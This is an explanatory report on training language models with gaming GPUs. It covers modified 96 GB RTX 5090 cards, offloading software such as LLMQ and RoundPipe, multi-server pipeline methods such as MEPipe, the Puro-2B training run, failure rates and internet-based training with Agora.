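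A second card appeared on Goofish in November, in a complete PC offered only to business customers. The price was about $900,000, which TecStudio's *RTX 5090 modificada aparece à venda com 96 GB de memória* (2026) describes as provisional. HardverFokusz's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026) reports a die marked GB202-300-A1, sixteen 3 GB Samsung memory chips, and a date code for week 32 of 2025. Those chips total only 48 GB, so the card would need another sixteen on the other side of the board to reach 96 GB.

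The technician VIK-on doubted that it was a converted gaming card and thought the seller had started from an RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q, which ships with 96 GB and costs at least €16,500.

The die is marked GB202-300, which complicates this explanation, because TweakTown's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 X Blackwell workstation card spotted* lists the professional version as GB202-870. If both the marking and VIK-on's identification are right, somebody may have put a gaming die on a professional board, perhaps to repair a card whose GPU had failed. That would also explain the listing better than relabelling, since a seller would gain little by passing off a professional card as a modified gaming card. But workshops could make such hybrids only as fast as they found spare professional boards.

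A short test should let a buyer easily tell a Max-Q from an RTX 5090, because the Max-Q has more working units and is about twice as fast in BF16 with FP32 accumulation. Without such a test, neither listing is good evidence that workshops can turn ordinary RTX 5090s into 96 GB cards at a reasonable price.

Earlier claims also call for caution. TechRadar's *An Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 with 96GB of GDDR7 memory?* concluded that a supposed 96 GB RTX 5090 in shipping records was probably a professional card. Another seller offered a 128 GB version for about $13,200. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 128 GB GPU Spotted* noted that this card would need 4 GB chips, which no manufacturer sold, and might be a hoax.

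### Noise, heat and reliability

There seem to be no published measurements of how loud or hot converted cards get, or how often they fail. Harper says blower coolers have disadvantages for powerful GPUs but gives no figures. Small fans have to spin fast to remove several hundred watts, so the cards are almost certainly loud. The noise matters in an office or university laboratory, but hardly at all in a datacentre.

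Heat is a bigger concern on cards with extra memory. Half the memory chips are on the back of the board, away from the main heat sink, and in a packed server another card sits right beside them. NVIDIA deals with the same problem on its professional cards, but it tests the cooler and board together, which may not have been done for a workshop's kit.

Soldering adds another risk, because the die and the original memory chips go through at least two extra rounds of heating. Some of the added chips may also be second-hand, as VIK-on's were. A card can pass a short test and still develop a bad joint after months of heating up and cooling down. Such faults disrupt training, because a run across many cards usually stops when one of them fails. An unnoticed memory error can also spoil results without stopping the run, and heise online lists error-correcting memory among the RTX PRO 6000's advantages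 over the RTX 5090.

A future driver update could also stop these cards from working, because NVIDIA has no reason to keep its drivers compatible with modified firmware. No public report describes this happening on a large scale, and owners can often avoid the problem by keeping an older driver. 3DTested had not seen NVIDIA investigate the conversion businesses.

The original warranty is almost certainly worthless after a conversion, because the workshop keeps only the die and the memory from the manufacturer's card. The buyer has to rely on the seller for repairs or replacement. That may be good enough for a datacentre near a Shenzhen workshop, but it is much less useful to someone who ordered a single card from abroad.

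## How one server of gaming cards performs in training

A server with four RTX 4090s can train a 32-billion-parameter model at about half of the cards' peak speed. In 2023, both theory and measurement suggested that gaming cards were unfit for such work. The chip has not changed, but programmers have since learned to keep most of the model in the host computer's memory and copy it to the cards while they calculate. Within one server, the card's main limit is now its arithmetic speed, which early critics considered its strong point.

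### The 2023 case against the RTX 4090

*Why RTX 4090 Beats H100 for LLM Inference but Fails at Training*, an article by Baobao Algorithm Notes, argues that the RTX 4090 is good for running models but not for training them. Training its example model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, requires over 1.8 TB of memory for activations, gradients and optimiser state, and an RTX 4090 has 24 GB. The model must therefore be split over many cards, but tensor parallelism sends more data than the PCIe link can carry, and a long pipeline needs too much memory for activations. Adrian (2025) made the same argument two years later in *Why A100/H100 Beat RTX 4090 for Large-Model Training*.

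Both articles overstate the RTX 4090's arithmetic speed, treating it as roughly equal to an A100's. They use the card's 330 TFLOP/s peak with FP16 accumulation instead of the 165 TFLOP/s peak that applies to ordinary training. Baobao Algorithm Notes calculates that training Llama 2 70B in a month would take about 2,400 A100s, and gives 2,048 as the minimum number of RTX 4090s. At the same utilisation, training it in a month would take about 4,500 RTX 4090s.

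*Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared servers with eight A800s, eight RTX 4090s and eight RTX 3090s. With a full copy of Llama 2 7B on every card, both gaming servers ran out of memory. When software divided the weights, gradients and optimiser state among the cards, the RTX 4090 server processed 129 tokens per second and the A800 server 5,491. The paper says that the A800s were more than 50 times as fast in every test except those with 4-bit weights, but in its own results they were 4 to 43 times as fast as the RTX 4090s.

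In those tests, each card worked on a single sequence of 350 tokens at a time. The researchers then repeated them with the largest batches that would fit. With recomputation, and with weights and optimiser state in host memory, the RTX 4090 server went from 65 tokens per second to 3,595. The best A800 result was 27,937, almost eight times as fast. Zhang and colleagues reasonably concluded that servers with more memory and faster links were better for full training. But the 55-fold gain from larger batches suggested that software, rather than the card, was responsible for much of the gap.

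### Hiding slow links behind arithmetic

Offloading means moving weights to host memory. The card fetches one layer's weights over PCIe, does that layer's arithmetic, and then overwrites them with a later layer's weights. Whether this slows training depends on how many tokens the card processes each time it fetches a layer.

An RTX 4090's PCIe link can deliver 32 GB/s, or 16 billion BF16 weights per second. In the forward pass, each weight takes two operations per token, and the card performs 165 trillion operations per second. Copying and calculating therefore take equally long when the batch contains

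165 × 10¹² / (2 × 16 × 10⁹) ≈ 5,200 tokens.

If a batch has more tokens than that, the next layer's weights can arrive while the card is still working on the current layer; otherwise the card has to wait for them. The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the model, because a larger layer takes longer both to copy and to compute. An RTX 5090 needs only about 3,300 tokens, since its link is twice as fast but its arithmetic is only 27 per cent faster. A batch of 350 tokens is far too small for either card to avoid waiting.

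Copying is easier to hide behind arithmetic in the backward pass than in the forward pass. According to the RoundPipe paper by Luo and colleagues, the backward pass involves about three times as much arithmetic, including recomputation, but only about twice as much copying.

To overlap data transfer with computation, software reserves space on the card for two layers. The card computes with one while the other loads, and then they swap roles. This is called double buffering. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *MegaTrain* that switching it off cut training speed by 31 per cent even on a GH200, an NVIDIA accelerator with a much faster connection to host memory than a gaming card has.

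Several cards in one server also share the host's memory bandwidth. Eight RTX 4090s fetching weights at full speed would need 256 GB/s, more than the 205 GB/s that the workstation in the MegaTrain tests could supply. The single-card calculation is therefore optimistic for a full server, unless the cards don't all have to fetch the same weights.

### Making room for a large batch

With large batches, the card can compute while data is being copied, but they also produce more activations, which have to fit in the card's memory. Recomputation solves most of this problem by keeping only the input to each layer and calculating the other activations again when they are needed. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this cuts the activations for a 16,000-token sequence from 68 GB to about 4 GB. The model has 32 layers, and the input to each is 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes per token.

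Luo and colleagues found that recomputing a layer on an RTX 4090 was 2.4 to 5.8 times as fast as reloading its activations from host memory over PCIe. Software usually recomputes what happens inside each layer and, if GPU memory is still short, sends only the layer inputs to the host.

LLMQ, the training program by Schultheis and Alistarh, shows how far such methods can go on a small card. Their test case was the RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card with 16 GB of memory. Without recomputation or offloading, it could train a 0.5-billion-parameter model but not one with 1.5 billion. They then made these changes:

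- Storing Adam's averages in BF16 and recomputing activations made room for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with two sequences at a time. Moving the averages to host memory raised that to 12.
- Moving the main copy of the weights to the host as well made room for 3 billion parameters, with eight sequences at a time.
- Offloading the remaining layer inputs raised the batch for that model to 10 sequences. Splitting the output layer and attention into smaller chunks raised it to 24, because these two parts had been using large amounts of temporary memory.
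- With such large batches, the card had time to send gradients to the host too. It then needed to hold only two layers at once and could train a 7-billion-parameter model.

At that point the host's memory became the constraint. The 7-billion-parameter model needed about 54 GB of it, close to the limit of an expensive gaming PC.

LLMQ uses only about 8 bytes per parameter, half the usual 16, partly because it keeps no FP32 copy of the weights. Without that copy, ordinary rounding to BF16 would be risky, because many weight updates are too small to change a BF16 number and would be lost. LLMQ instead uses stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average.

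The evidence for this kind of low-precision training is encouraging but limited. Schultheis and Alistarh trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, and the loss in FP8 closely followed the loss in BF16. Both runs used LLMQ, though, so the comparison tests 8-bit arithmetic more than it tests training without an FP32 copy. Schultheis and Alistarh also acknowledge that low-precision training sometimes works in short runs but fails in long ones.

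FP8 makes training faster but saves little memory. On one RTX 4090, it raised the training speed of a 7-billion-parameter model by 59 per cent over BF16. The largest possible gain was about 83 per cent, because attention and the output layer stay in 16 bits and converting numbers to 8 bits takes time. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the gain was only 20 per cent.

### Four RTX 4090s with LLMQ

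The table shows LLMQ's FP8 speed in tokens per second, with utilisation in brackets. The L40S is NVIDIA's datacentre card with the same die as the RTX 4090.

| Parameters | One RTX 4090 | Four RTX 4090s | Four L40Ss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20,000 (69%) | 71,000 (60%) | 81,000 (31%) |
| 3 billion | 10,600 (68%) | 38,000 (61%) | 45,000 (32%) |
| 7 billion | 4,300 (61%) | 16,500 (58%) | 21,000 (34%) |
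| 14 billion | 2,000 (55%) | 7,800 (54%) | 10,000 (31%) |
| 32 billion | – | 3,400 (51%) | 4,200 (29%) |

A single RTX 4090 running LLMQ is faster on a 7-billion-parameter model than the whole eight-card server was in the 2023 benchmark. Part of the speedup comes from FP8. Even in BF16, four cards process 10,900 tokens per second, three times as many as the eight did in 2023. The models and sequence lengths were not identical, but those differences can't explain a sixfold gain per card.

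Four cards train the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models 3.8 to 3.9 times as fast as one. That is close to the ideal fourfold speedup, even though the cards can't exchange data directly and all their traffic goes through the host.

Much of this efficiency comes from how LLMQ copies data. Most training software relies on NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. NCCL runs on the same processing units that do the arithmetic, and on the RTX 4090s it left much of the PCIe bandwidth unused. LLMQ instead uses the GPU's copy engines, which are separate circuits that only move data.

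Fetching weights this way is simple, but combining gradients is harder because it requires addition, which a copy engine cannot do. LLMQ therefore separates the copying from the adding. Each card is responsible for one part of a layer's gradient and first adds its own contribution to its running total. This frees some memory, which the copy engines gradually fill with the other cards' contributions while the processing units start on the next layer. When that layer is done, the card adds up the contributions it has received.

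With NCCL alone, four RTX 4090s trained the 14-billion-parameter model at 4,300 tokens per second. Using the copy engines only for gradients raised the speed to 5,300, using them only for weights raised it to 6,300, and using them for both raised it to 7,800. On the L40Ss, which can transfer data directly, using them for both raised the speed only from 9,500 to 9,900. In BF16, LLMQ trained this model on the four gaming cards twice as fast as LLaMA-Factory, an established training program. On a single card, the two programs were almost equally fast.

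The L40S trained the two largest models only about 1.25 times as fast as the RTX 4090, although its rated BF16 peak with FP32 accumulation, 362 TFLOP/s, is 2.2 times as high. Schultheis and Alistarh think the L40Ss were slowing down to stay within their power or temperature limits. When they multiplied two very large matrices on one L40S, it reached only 270 TFLOP/s. In a similar test, an RTX 4090 reached about 170 TFLOP/s, slightly above its rated peak.

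The real difference in arithmetic speed was therefore closer to 1.6 times than 2.2. The rest of the shortfall may have come from copying, since a faster chip needs a larger batch to hide the copying time, or from extra heat when four cards run together for a long time. NVIDIA's limit on FP32 accumulation is thus less of a disadvantage for the RTX 4090 in practice than its specifications suggest, at least compared with a card that lacks the power to reach its full speed.

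Weaker gaming cards can be more efficient. The RTX 5060 Ti trained the 7-billion-parameter model at only 1,400 tokens per second, but its utilisation was 70 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the RTX 4090. The 5060 Ti has about a third of the 4090's arithmetic speed but the same PCIe bandwidth, so it has more time to overlap each transfer with computation.

### Eight RTX 4090s with RoundPipe

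LLMQ splits each batch across the cards, so every card needs every layer's weights. RoundPipe uses a pipeline instead. One card fetches a group of layers and runs several small batches through it before another card takes over with the next group. Each set of weights crosses PCIe once per round instead of once per card, which reduces competition for host memory.

Ordinary pipelines assign each stage permanently to one card. The other cards then have to wait for the one with the large output layer, and Luo and colleagues found that cards could be idle up to 30 per cent of the time. RoundPipe keeps the weights in host memory, so any card can run any stage. It gives stages to the cards in rotation and no longer needs the same number of stages on each one. It also divides the model differently for the forward and backward passes. Three layers in the forward pass take about as long as one in the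 backward pass with recomputation, so a forward stage typically has three layers and a backward stage has one.

RoundPipe updates the weights on the host's processor while the GPUs begin the next step. This saves time, but each step uses weights one update out of date. Earlier research found that this delay does not harm training. In a simulation based on measured layer times, the method reduced idle time to under 4.5 per cent.

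On a server with eight RTX 4090s, RoundPipe was 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the best existing program for models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. A version that waited for each weight update was 1.15 to 1.63 times as fast. The tests measured speed over ten steps and did not train models to completion.

The paper reports that the RTX 4090 server running RoundPipe reached at least 76 per cent of the speed of a server with eight A800s running other software. The A800 server cost 3.5 times as much to rent. RoundPipe also made the A800 server up to 1.47 times as fast as it was with the other software, mainly on larger models. With the same software on both servers, the RTX 4090s would probably fall noticeably below 76 per cent of the A800s' speed on those models.

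The cards' peak speeds suggest the same. With FP32 accumulation, an RTX 4090 has 53 per cent of an A800's peak arithmetic speed, so it can exceed 53 per cent of the A800's training speed only when the A800 reaches a smaller fraction of its own peak. A well-tuned A800 server should be nearly twice as fast. Even so, half the speed of an accelerator server is far better than the 2023 benchmark suggested.

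RoundPipe also relies on host memory to fit large models on cards with little memory of their own. It needs about 20 bytes per parameter, or 161 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model and 653 GB for a 32-billion-parameter model. In return, the number of cards no longer limits sequence length. One RTX 4090 can train the 32-billion-parameter model on sequences of 28,000 tokens, just as eight can, but more slowly.

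### Two versions of the same utilisation

LLMQ's efficiency figure depends heavily on which peak speed it is compared with. The program trains a 7-billion-parameter model in BF16 on one RTX 4090 at 2,700 tokens per second, or 116 TFLOP/s. That is 70 per cent of the card's 165 TFLOP/s peak for FP32 accumulation, but only 35 per cent of the 330 TFLOP/s peak that the early critics used.

The lower figure would suggest that slow links and small memory waste two-thirds of the card's computing power. The higher one means that better software could help only a little, since even perfect software would be only 1.4 times as fast. The correct peak for BF16 is 165 TFLOP/s. The matrix test confirms this, because the card reached about 170 TFLOP/s with no communication and a matrix large enough to keep it busy.

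LLMQ's 8-bit results use 330 TFLOP/s, the correct figure for FP8 with FP32 accumulation. If the card ran its 8-bit operations at that speed and its 16-bit ones at 165 TFLOP/s, it could process about 7,000 tokens per second with the 7-billion-parameter model. It actually processes 4,300, or 61 per cent of that, as the table shows.

The same confusion affects MegaTrain, which lists peaks of 142 TFLOP/s for the RTX 3090 and 155 for the RTX A6000, a professional card with the same die. Training a 7-billion-parameter model, the cards sustained 35 and 56 TFLOP/s respectively, or 25 and 36 per cent of those peaks. But the RTX 3090's peak with FP32 accumulation is only 71 TFLOP/s. It reached 49 per cent of that, a higher utilisation than the A6000's, despite having half the memory and a PCIe link half as fast.

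### Full training, fine-tuning and adapters

People often mix up three kinds of training when they describe what gaming cards can do. Training from scratch, or pretraining, starts with random weights. Full fine-tuning starts with a pretrained model and adjusts all its weights, usually on much less text than pretraining uses. Adapter training keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

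Pretraining and full fine-tuning need the same memory and the same arithmetic per token, so LLMQ's speeds apply to both, but they differ in the number of tokens. The next table shows estimates of how long four RTX 4090s would take at those speeds. The estimates are based on 100 million tokens for fine-tuning and 20 tokens per parameter for pretraining, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing.

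| Parameters | Pretraining | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5 days | 23 minutes |
| 7 billion | 98 days | 1.7 hours |
| 14 billion | 1.1 years | 3.6 hours |
| 32 billion | 6 years | 8 hours |

One server can therefore fine-tune every model that fits, but it can pretrain only the small ones in a reasonable time. Companies train small models on far more text than the rule suggests. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take four RTX 4090s around 29 years. Pretraining such a model on gaming cards requires many servers.

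Fine-tuning on a single card is already practical. Schultheis and Alistarh fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on school mathematics problems in about half an hour on one RTX 4090. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model's score rose from 6 per cent to about 36 per cent, and using FP8 did not reduce accuracy.

MegaTrain is also mainly useful for fine-tuning. Its main result, full training of a 120-billion-parameter model on one GPU, required an H200 and 1.5 TB of host memory. On one RTX 3090, it trained a 7-billion-parameter model at 768 tokens per second and a 14-billion-parameter model at 341. At the slower speed, fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would take about eight hours, but pretraining by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would take 26 years.

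Adapters reduce the memory needed much further. The most common kind, LoRA, adds two narrow matrices alongside each large one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 32 trains a 4,096 by 32 matrix and a 32 by 4,096 matrix, which together hold about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Only these two matrices need gradients and optimiser state. A variant, QLoRA, also compresses the frozen original weights to 4 bits.

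In reports about gaming cards, the largest models are usually trained through adapters. In March 2024 the research company Answer.AI released software that could fine-tune an existing 70-billion-parameter model on two RTX 3090s or 4090s, though this was described as "training" the model (Willison, 2024, *You can now train a 70b language model at home*). QLoRA reduced the model to about 35 GB, and the software split it between the two cards. In the 2023 benchmark, eight RTX 4090s had already trained adapters for Llama 2 70B at around 200 tokens per second.

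RoundPipe's largest model, Qwen3-235B, was also trained only through adapters. Luo and colleagues used rank-32 adapters on eight RTX 4090s, with about 500 GB of host memory. Full training would need around 4.7 TB at RoundPipe's usual 20 bytes per parameter, nearly six times what their server had available.

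## How gaming cards perform across many servers

In published tests, clusters of up to about a hundred gaming cards have come close to the efficiency of accelerator clusters. Sixty-four RTX 4090s trained language models about as fast as 32 A100s, and the Tsinghua team trained all of Puro-2B on a cluster that grew from 24 to 96 RTX 5090s. Both teams divided the work so that very little data passed between cards. Nobody seems to have published a training run on thousands of gaming cards in one place, where exchanging gradients would take up more of the training time and failures would be more common.

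### The network between servers

All the cards in one server can access the same host memory. Schultheis and Alistarh relied on this in LLMQ, which they built for a single workstation. Separate servers share no memory, so they have to exchange data over a network, which is usually slower than PCIe.

*MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a cluster of eight servers with eight RTX 4090s each. The servers' network carried 100 gigabits per second, or 12.5 GB/s, in each direction. When all eight cards in a server use it at once, each gets about 1.6 GB/s, a twentieth of its PCIe bandwidth.

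The effect on tensor parallelism is severe. Suppose eight RTX 4090s share a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, 38 layers and 5,120 numbers per token. One sequence of 4,096 tokens gives each card about 240 milliseconds of arithmetic at peak speed. The transfers compare as follows:

- With tensor parallelism, each card sends about 11 GB per sequence. This takes 350 milliseconds over PCIe and 7 seconds over a 1.6 GB/s share of the network.
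- With pipeline parallelism, a card in the middle of the pipeline sends 84 MB. This takes 3 milliseconds over PCIe and 54 over the network.

Sun and colleagues therefore ruled out tensor parallelism and combined pipelines with data parallelism, as the Puro-2B team later did.

A pipeline can't have more stages than the model has layers, so a large cluster has to run many copies of the pipeline side by side, each with its own share of the batch. The batch can't grow indefinitely, because very large batches can slow down learning. Sun and colleagues use a reference batch of 1,024 sequences per step, the figure they give for Llama 2. On 2,048 cards in eight-stage pipelines, each of the 256 pipelines would get only four sequences per step. With a simple schedule, the cards would then be idle 64 per cent of the time.

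### How MEPipe slices a sequence

Memory is the other problem with pipelines. The first card has to start several sequences before any gradients come back, and it must keep each one's activations until then. With eight stages, it holds activations for an eighth of the layers but for up to eight sequences, which can take as much memory as one sequence's activations for the whole model. Adding stages doesn't help, because the number of sequences in progress rises at the same rate. For the 13-billion-parameter model, these activations probably take over 20 GB, judging by the 68 GB that an 8-billion-parameter Llama needs for 16,000 tokens. The card's 24 GB must also hold part of the model.

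MEPipe cuts each sequence into slices, for example four slices of 1,024 tokens, and sends them through the pipeline one after another. This gives the same result as processing the whole sequence at once, because each token in these models depends only on the tokens before it. To process the third slice, a card needs only the attention data its own layers computed for the first two, which it has kept.

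An earlier system, TeraPipe, also used slices, but it finished every forward pass before starting the first backward pass. Its cards therefore had to keep the activations of the whole batch. MEPipe starts the backward pass as soon as all the slices of the first sequence have gone through. After that, each card alternates between forward and backward slices and frees memory as it goes. If the pipeline has p stages and each sequence has s slices, with s no larger than p, the first card's peak is

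(p + s − 1) / (p × s)

of one sequence's activations for the whole model. With eight stages and four slices, that is 11/32, or about a third.

Slicing also reduces idle time because it gives the pipeline more, smaller pieces to work on. Four sequences cut into four slices each make 16 pieces, which lowers the idle share in an eight-stage pipeline from 64 to 30 per cent.

The method needs no extra arithmetic, unlike recomputing activations, and adds no traffic between cards. But it makes the matrices smaller, which GPUs handle less efficiently. Cutting each sequence into eight slices slowed the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model by 12.6 per cent.

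Slices also take unequal time, since later tokens attend to more earlier tokens, and this leaves some cards idle. In the backward pass, the previous stage needs the gradient for a layer's input at once, but the gradient for the layer's weights is not needed until the end of the step. MEPipe therefore queues the weight-gradient calculations and runs them one matrix at a time whenever a card would otherwise be idle. This made training 9.4 per cent faster.

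### 64 RTX 4090s against 32 A100s

Sun and colleagues compared their RTX 4090 cluster with four servers of eight A100s each. The A100s had NVLink inside each server, and the network between servers was eight times as fast as the RTX 4090 cluster's. Both clusters trained Llama 2 models, each with two layers removed, on 128 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step. In the table, utilisation is the share of each card's peak speed with FP32 accumulation, the mode used in the tests.

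| | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 34 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step time, 64 RTX 4090s (ms) | 3,171 | 5,852 | 17,043 |
| Step time, 32 A100s (ms) | 3,216 | 6,131 | 16,167 |
| TFLOP/s per RTX 4090 | 111.7 | 116.0 | 101.5 |
| TFLOP/s per A100 | 220.4 | 221.4 | 213.9 |
| Utilisation, RTX 4090 | 68% | 70% | 61% |
| Utilisation, A100 | 71% | 71% | 69% |
| RTX 4090s needed to match one A100 | 1.97 | 1.91 | 2.11 |

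Two RTX 4090s therefore did about the work of one A100. On the two smaller models, both cards reached nearly the same share of their peak speed, so slow links and small memory barely slowed the RTX 4090s. Almost all of the gap came from NVIDIA's half-speed limit on FP32 accumulation. Sun and colleagues report only 35 per cent utilisation for the RTX 4090 on the 13-billion-parameter model because they divide by the card's higher peak with FP16 accumulation.

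The 34-billion-parameter model came closer to the memory limit. Even with the model split into 16 stages, the weights, gradients and optimiser state took about 15 GB on each card. That left only about 5 GB for activations, so MEPipe had to cut each sequence into 16 slices. Three of the four existing pipeline methods ran out of memory, and the fourth fitted only by recomputing activations. MEPipe was 1.22 times as fast as the fourth method.

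With 128 sequences per step, each card had as much work as it would have in a 512-card cluster training on Llama 2's full batch. The researchers also tried 64 and 32 sequences on the 13-billion-parameter model, to imitate 1,024 and 2,048 cards. As the batch shrank, MEPipe's speedup over the best existing method grew from 1.36 times to 1.49 and then 1.68. These smaller batches reproduce the idle time of a large cluster, but not its network traffic or failures. The published comparison with A100s covers only the largest batch.

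Each test ran for 100 steps, and the times are averages over the last ten. The team based its claim that the gaming cards were 2.5 times as cost-effective on these times. They are good evidence of speed, but 100 steps are too few to produce a usable model.

### Puro-2B, from start to finish

Two of the MEPipe researchers also worked on Puro-2B, a model that Luo and colleagues trained from random weights on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training took 17.6 days and 22,514 GPU-hours. It ran entirely on RTX 5090s, according to the group's model card, thu-pacman's *Puro 2B Base*. The cluster quadrupled in size between the two training phases, after an investment firm supplied more cards.

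| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090s | 24 | 96 |
| Tokens | 439 billion | 960 billion |
| Time | 10.4 days | 7.2 days |
| Pipeline stages | 2 | 4 |
| Copies of the model | 12 | 24 |
| Median speed per card (TFLOP/s) | 238 | 192 |
| Utilisation | 73% | 59% |

The finished model scored slightly higher than Qwen2-1.5B and slightly lower than Qwen2.5-1.5B, two small open models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. Luo and colleagues ran all three through the same 15 tests and averaged each model's percentage scores.

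| | Qwen2-1.5B | Puro-2B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code (4 tests) | 40.3 | 43.5 | 47.5 |
| Reasoning and knowledge (11 tests) | 60.5 | 63.0 | 65.5 |
| All 15 tests | 55.1 | 57.8 | 60.7 |

The comparison favours Puro-2B a little, since it has about a third more parameters than the Qwen models. The team also did not search its whole training set for test questions. But Puro-2B took about a quarter of the computing that Luo and colleagues estimate for Qwen2-1.5B. That saving comes from better data and a better optimiser, which would help on any hardware. The run shows that a cluster of gaming cards can complete more than a trillion tokens of mostly 8-bit training and produce a competent small model.

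Training Puro-2B was still a small job by industry standards, taking about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the estimate for Llama 3 8B. A 2-billion-parameter model also needs little memory on each card when it is split across several. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model or cluster would need a new plan for communication and memory, and that the RTX 5090's 32 GB of memory could become a bottleneck.

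### What faster transfers gained

The Puro-2B team measured how much bandwidth the cards gained after lifting the two blocks in NVIDIA's software. The first four rows below show the effect of peer-to-peer transfer within a server, and the last shows the effect of direct network access between servers. "Combining" is the exchange that data parallelism uses to sum gradients.

| | Blocked (GB/s) | Unblocked (GB/s) |
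|---|---|---|
| One card to another, one direction | 31.5 | 56 |
| Two cards, both directions added | 32 | 111 |
| Combining across four cards on one processor | 16.3 | 46.3 |
| Combining across all eight cards in a server | 14.8 | 27.3 |
| Combining across 24 cards in three servers | 8.9 | 19.9 |

The delay before a transfer between two cards also fell, from 14.3 to 0.4 microseconds.

The server's layout limits the gain. Each server has two processors with four GPUs apiece, and combining data is much slower when it has to cross between processors. Each server also has only one 400-gigabit network card, attached to one processor, so half the GPUs can reach the network only through the other processor. Luo and colleagues expect that a second network card would help.

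The team also changed how the training software assigns work to cards. By default, the software spreads each pipeline over distant cards, but they kept each pipeline on neighbouring cards within a server, which made the run less sensitive to delays.

### From 24 cards to 96

Four times as many cards made training only 3.2 times as fast. The main reason is that the batch stayed at 1,536 sequences, so each card's share fell from 64 sequences per step to 16, while the cards still had to exchange gradients at every step.

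The longer pipeline also added idle time. By the simple formula, two stages with 64 pieces of work are idle 1.5 per cent of the time, and four stages with 32 pieces are idle 8.6 per cent. This increase would explain a little over a third of the loss in speed per card. The stages were hard to balance, too. In the second phase, three had nine layers each, and the last had one layer plus the large output layer.

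A training step took about 12.9 seconds on 24 cards and 4.1 on 96. If each step combines a fixed overhead with work that divides evenly among the cards, the overhead is about 1.1 seconds. Quadrupling the cards again, to 384, would then cut a step to about 1.8 seconds, making training only 2.2 times as fast. This estimate is rough because it rests on two measurements with different pipelines, but a model this small would clearly gain little from thousands of cards.

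Larger models should scale better, because wider layers do more arithmetic for each byte sent between stages. But they also need more memory, so training them on gaming cards takes more stages, and longer pipelines need more pieces of work to keep every card busy.

Public evidence of efficient training in one place covers clusters of up to 96 cards. Companies may have run bigger clusters without publishing anything. Some Chinese buyers have obtained thousands of gaming cards, and a business that trains models for its own use has little reason to describe its hardware, especially if the cards are under export restrictions.

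### Failures in a large cluster

One broken card usually stops a whole run, but Sun and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 1,000 RTX 4090s would lose less than 5 per cent of its time to failures. They assume one failure every 12 hours, a rate they take from Meta's log of training its OPT-175B model on A100s. That log covers about 1,000 GPUs over two months, according to *llm training at scale*, a page of technical notes. Sun and colleagues also assume that recovery takes a few minutes, which is possible if the software keeps recent copies of the training state in the servers' memory instead of on disk.

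The estimate's weak point is its assumption that RTX 4090s fail as rarely as A100s. There seems to be no published failure rate for RTX 4090s in training, but the highest rate at which the estimate would still hold is easy to calculate.

| Time between failures, 1,000 cards | Time lost with 5-minute recovery | Time lost with 30-minute recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (as assumed) | 0.7% | 4% |
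| 3 hours (four times as many failures) | 3% | 17% |
| 72 minutes (ten times as many) | 7% | 42% |

With five-minute recovery, the cards could fail seven times as often as A100s before the loss reached 5 per cent, so recovery time matters as much as the quality of the cards.

The 12-hour figure may also be too pessimistic for modern hardware. Meta's later run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s (cited in Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). At that rate, a thousand GPUs would have one interruption about every 51 hours, a quarter of the OPT-175B rate. Most of the Llama 3 interruptions came from faults in the GPUs or their memory.

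Gaming cards probably fail more often than accelerators. NVIDIA did not design them to run at full power for weeks in a packed server, and workshops have resoldered many of the cards in Chinese servers. A buyer also needs about 2,000 RTX 4090s to replace 1,000 A100s, which doubles the number of failures even if each card is equally reliable. The 5 per cent estimate is plausible for factory-built cards with fast recovery software, but optimistic for a cluster of converted cards that restarts from disk.

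Cards that slow down without failing could delay training more than cards that break. If one card overheats and lowers its clock speed, the rest have to wait for it at every step, and the recovery software doesn't restart anything because no card has failed.

### Training over the internet

Some projects train on gaming cards in people's homes. The largest publicly known run of this kind used Agora, a system that Avraham and colleagues built for the company Pluralis Research. Contributors need a connection of about 200 megabits per second, which is more than a thousand times slower than an RTX 4090's PCIe link. Ordinary data parallelism would take tens of minutes to exchange gradients once over a typical home connection.

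Agora gets around this in three ways:

- It splits the model into pipeline stages, so each contributor holds only one stage, and compresses the data that passes between stages about a hundredfold.
- Machines with the same stage don't combine gradients at every step. Each one updates its own copy of the weights, and from time to time they average a small part of the weights in the background.
- Coordinating programs send each piece of work to whichever machines are available, with faster ones getting more, so the run continues when somebody switches off a computer.

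In 2026 the company used Agora to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on about 500 billion tokens. The run lasted 40 days and used 330 contributors' machines, which joined 669 times and left 607 times. The final loss was close to that of an ordinary datacentre run. For each unit of peak computing power, Agora processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s.

That is impressive for home connections, but the total throughput was modest. The run processed 170,000 tokens per second, which took about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, half as many as the 96 RTX 5090s at Tsinghua performed.

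The run did not depend on gaming cards alone, either. Avraham and colleagues describe the contributors' machines as "predominantly consumer GPUs", but this refers to the number of machines, not their computing power, so a few accelerators could have done a large share of the work. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* explains that the company's runs also include rented cloud machines and small operators on GPU marketplaces. Pluralis added its own machines, which did the averaging in the design the team tested. In September 2026, the company trained a larger model, Pluralis-13B, but only on 62 billion tokens, as a test of the system.

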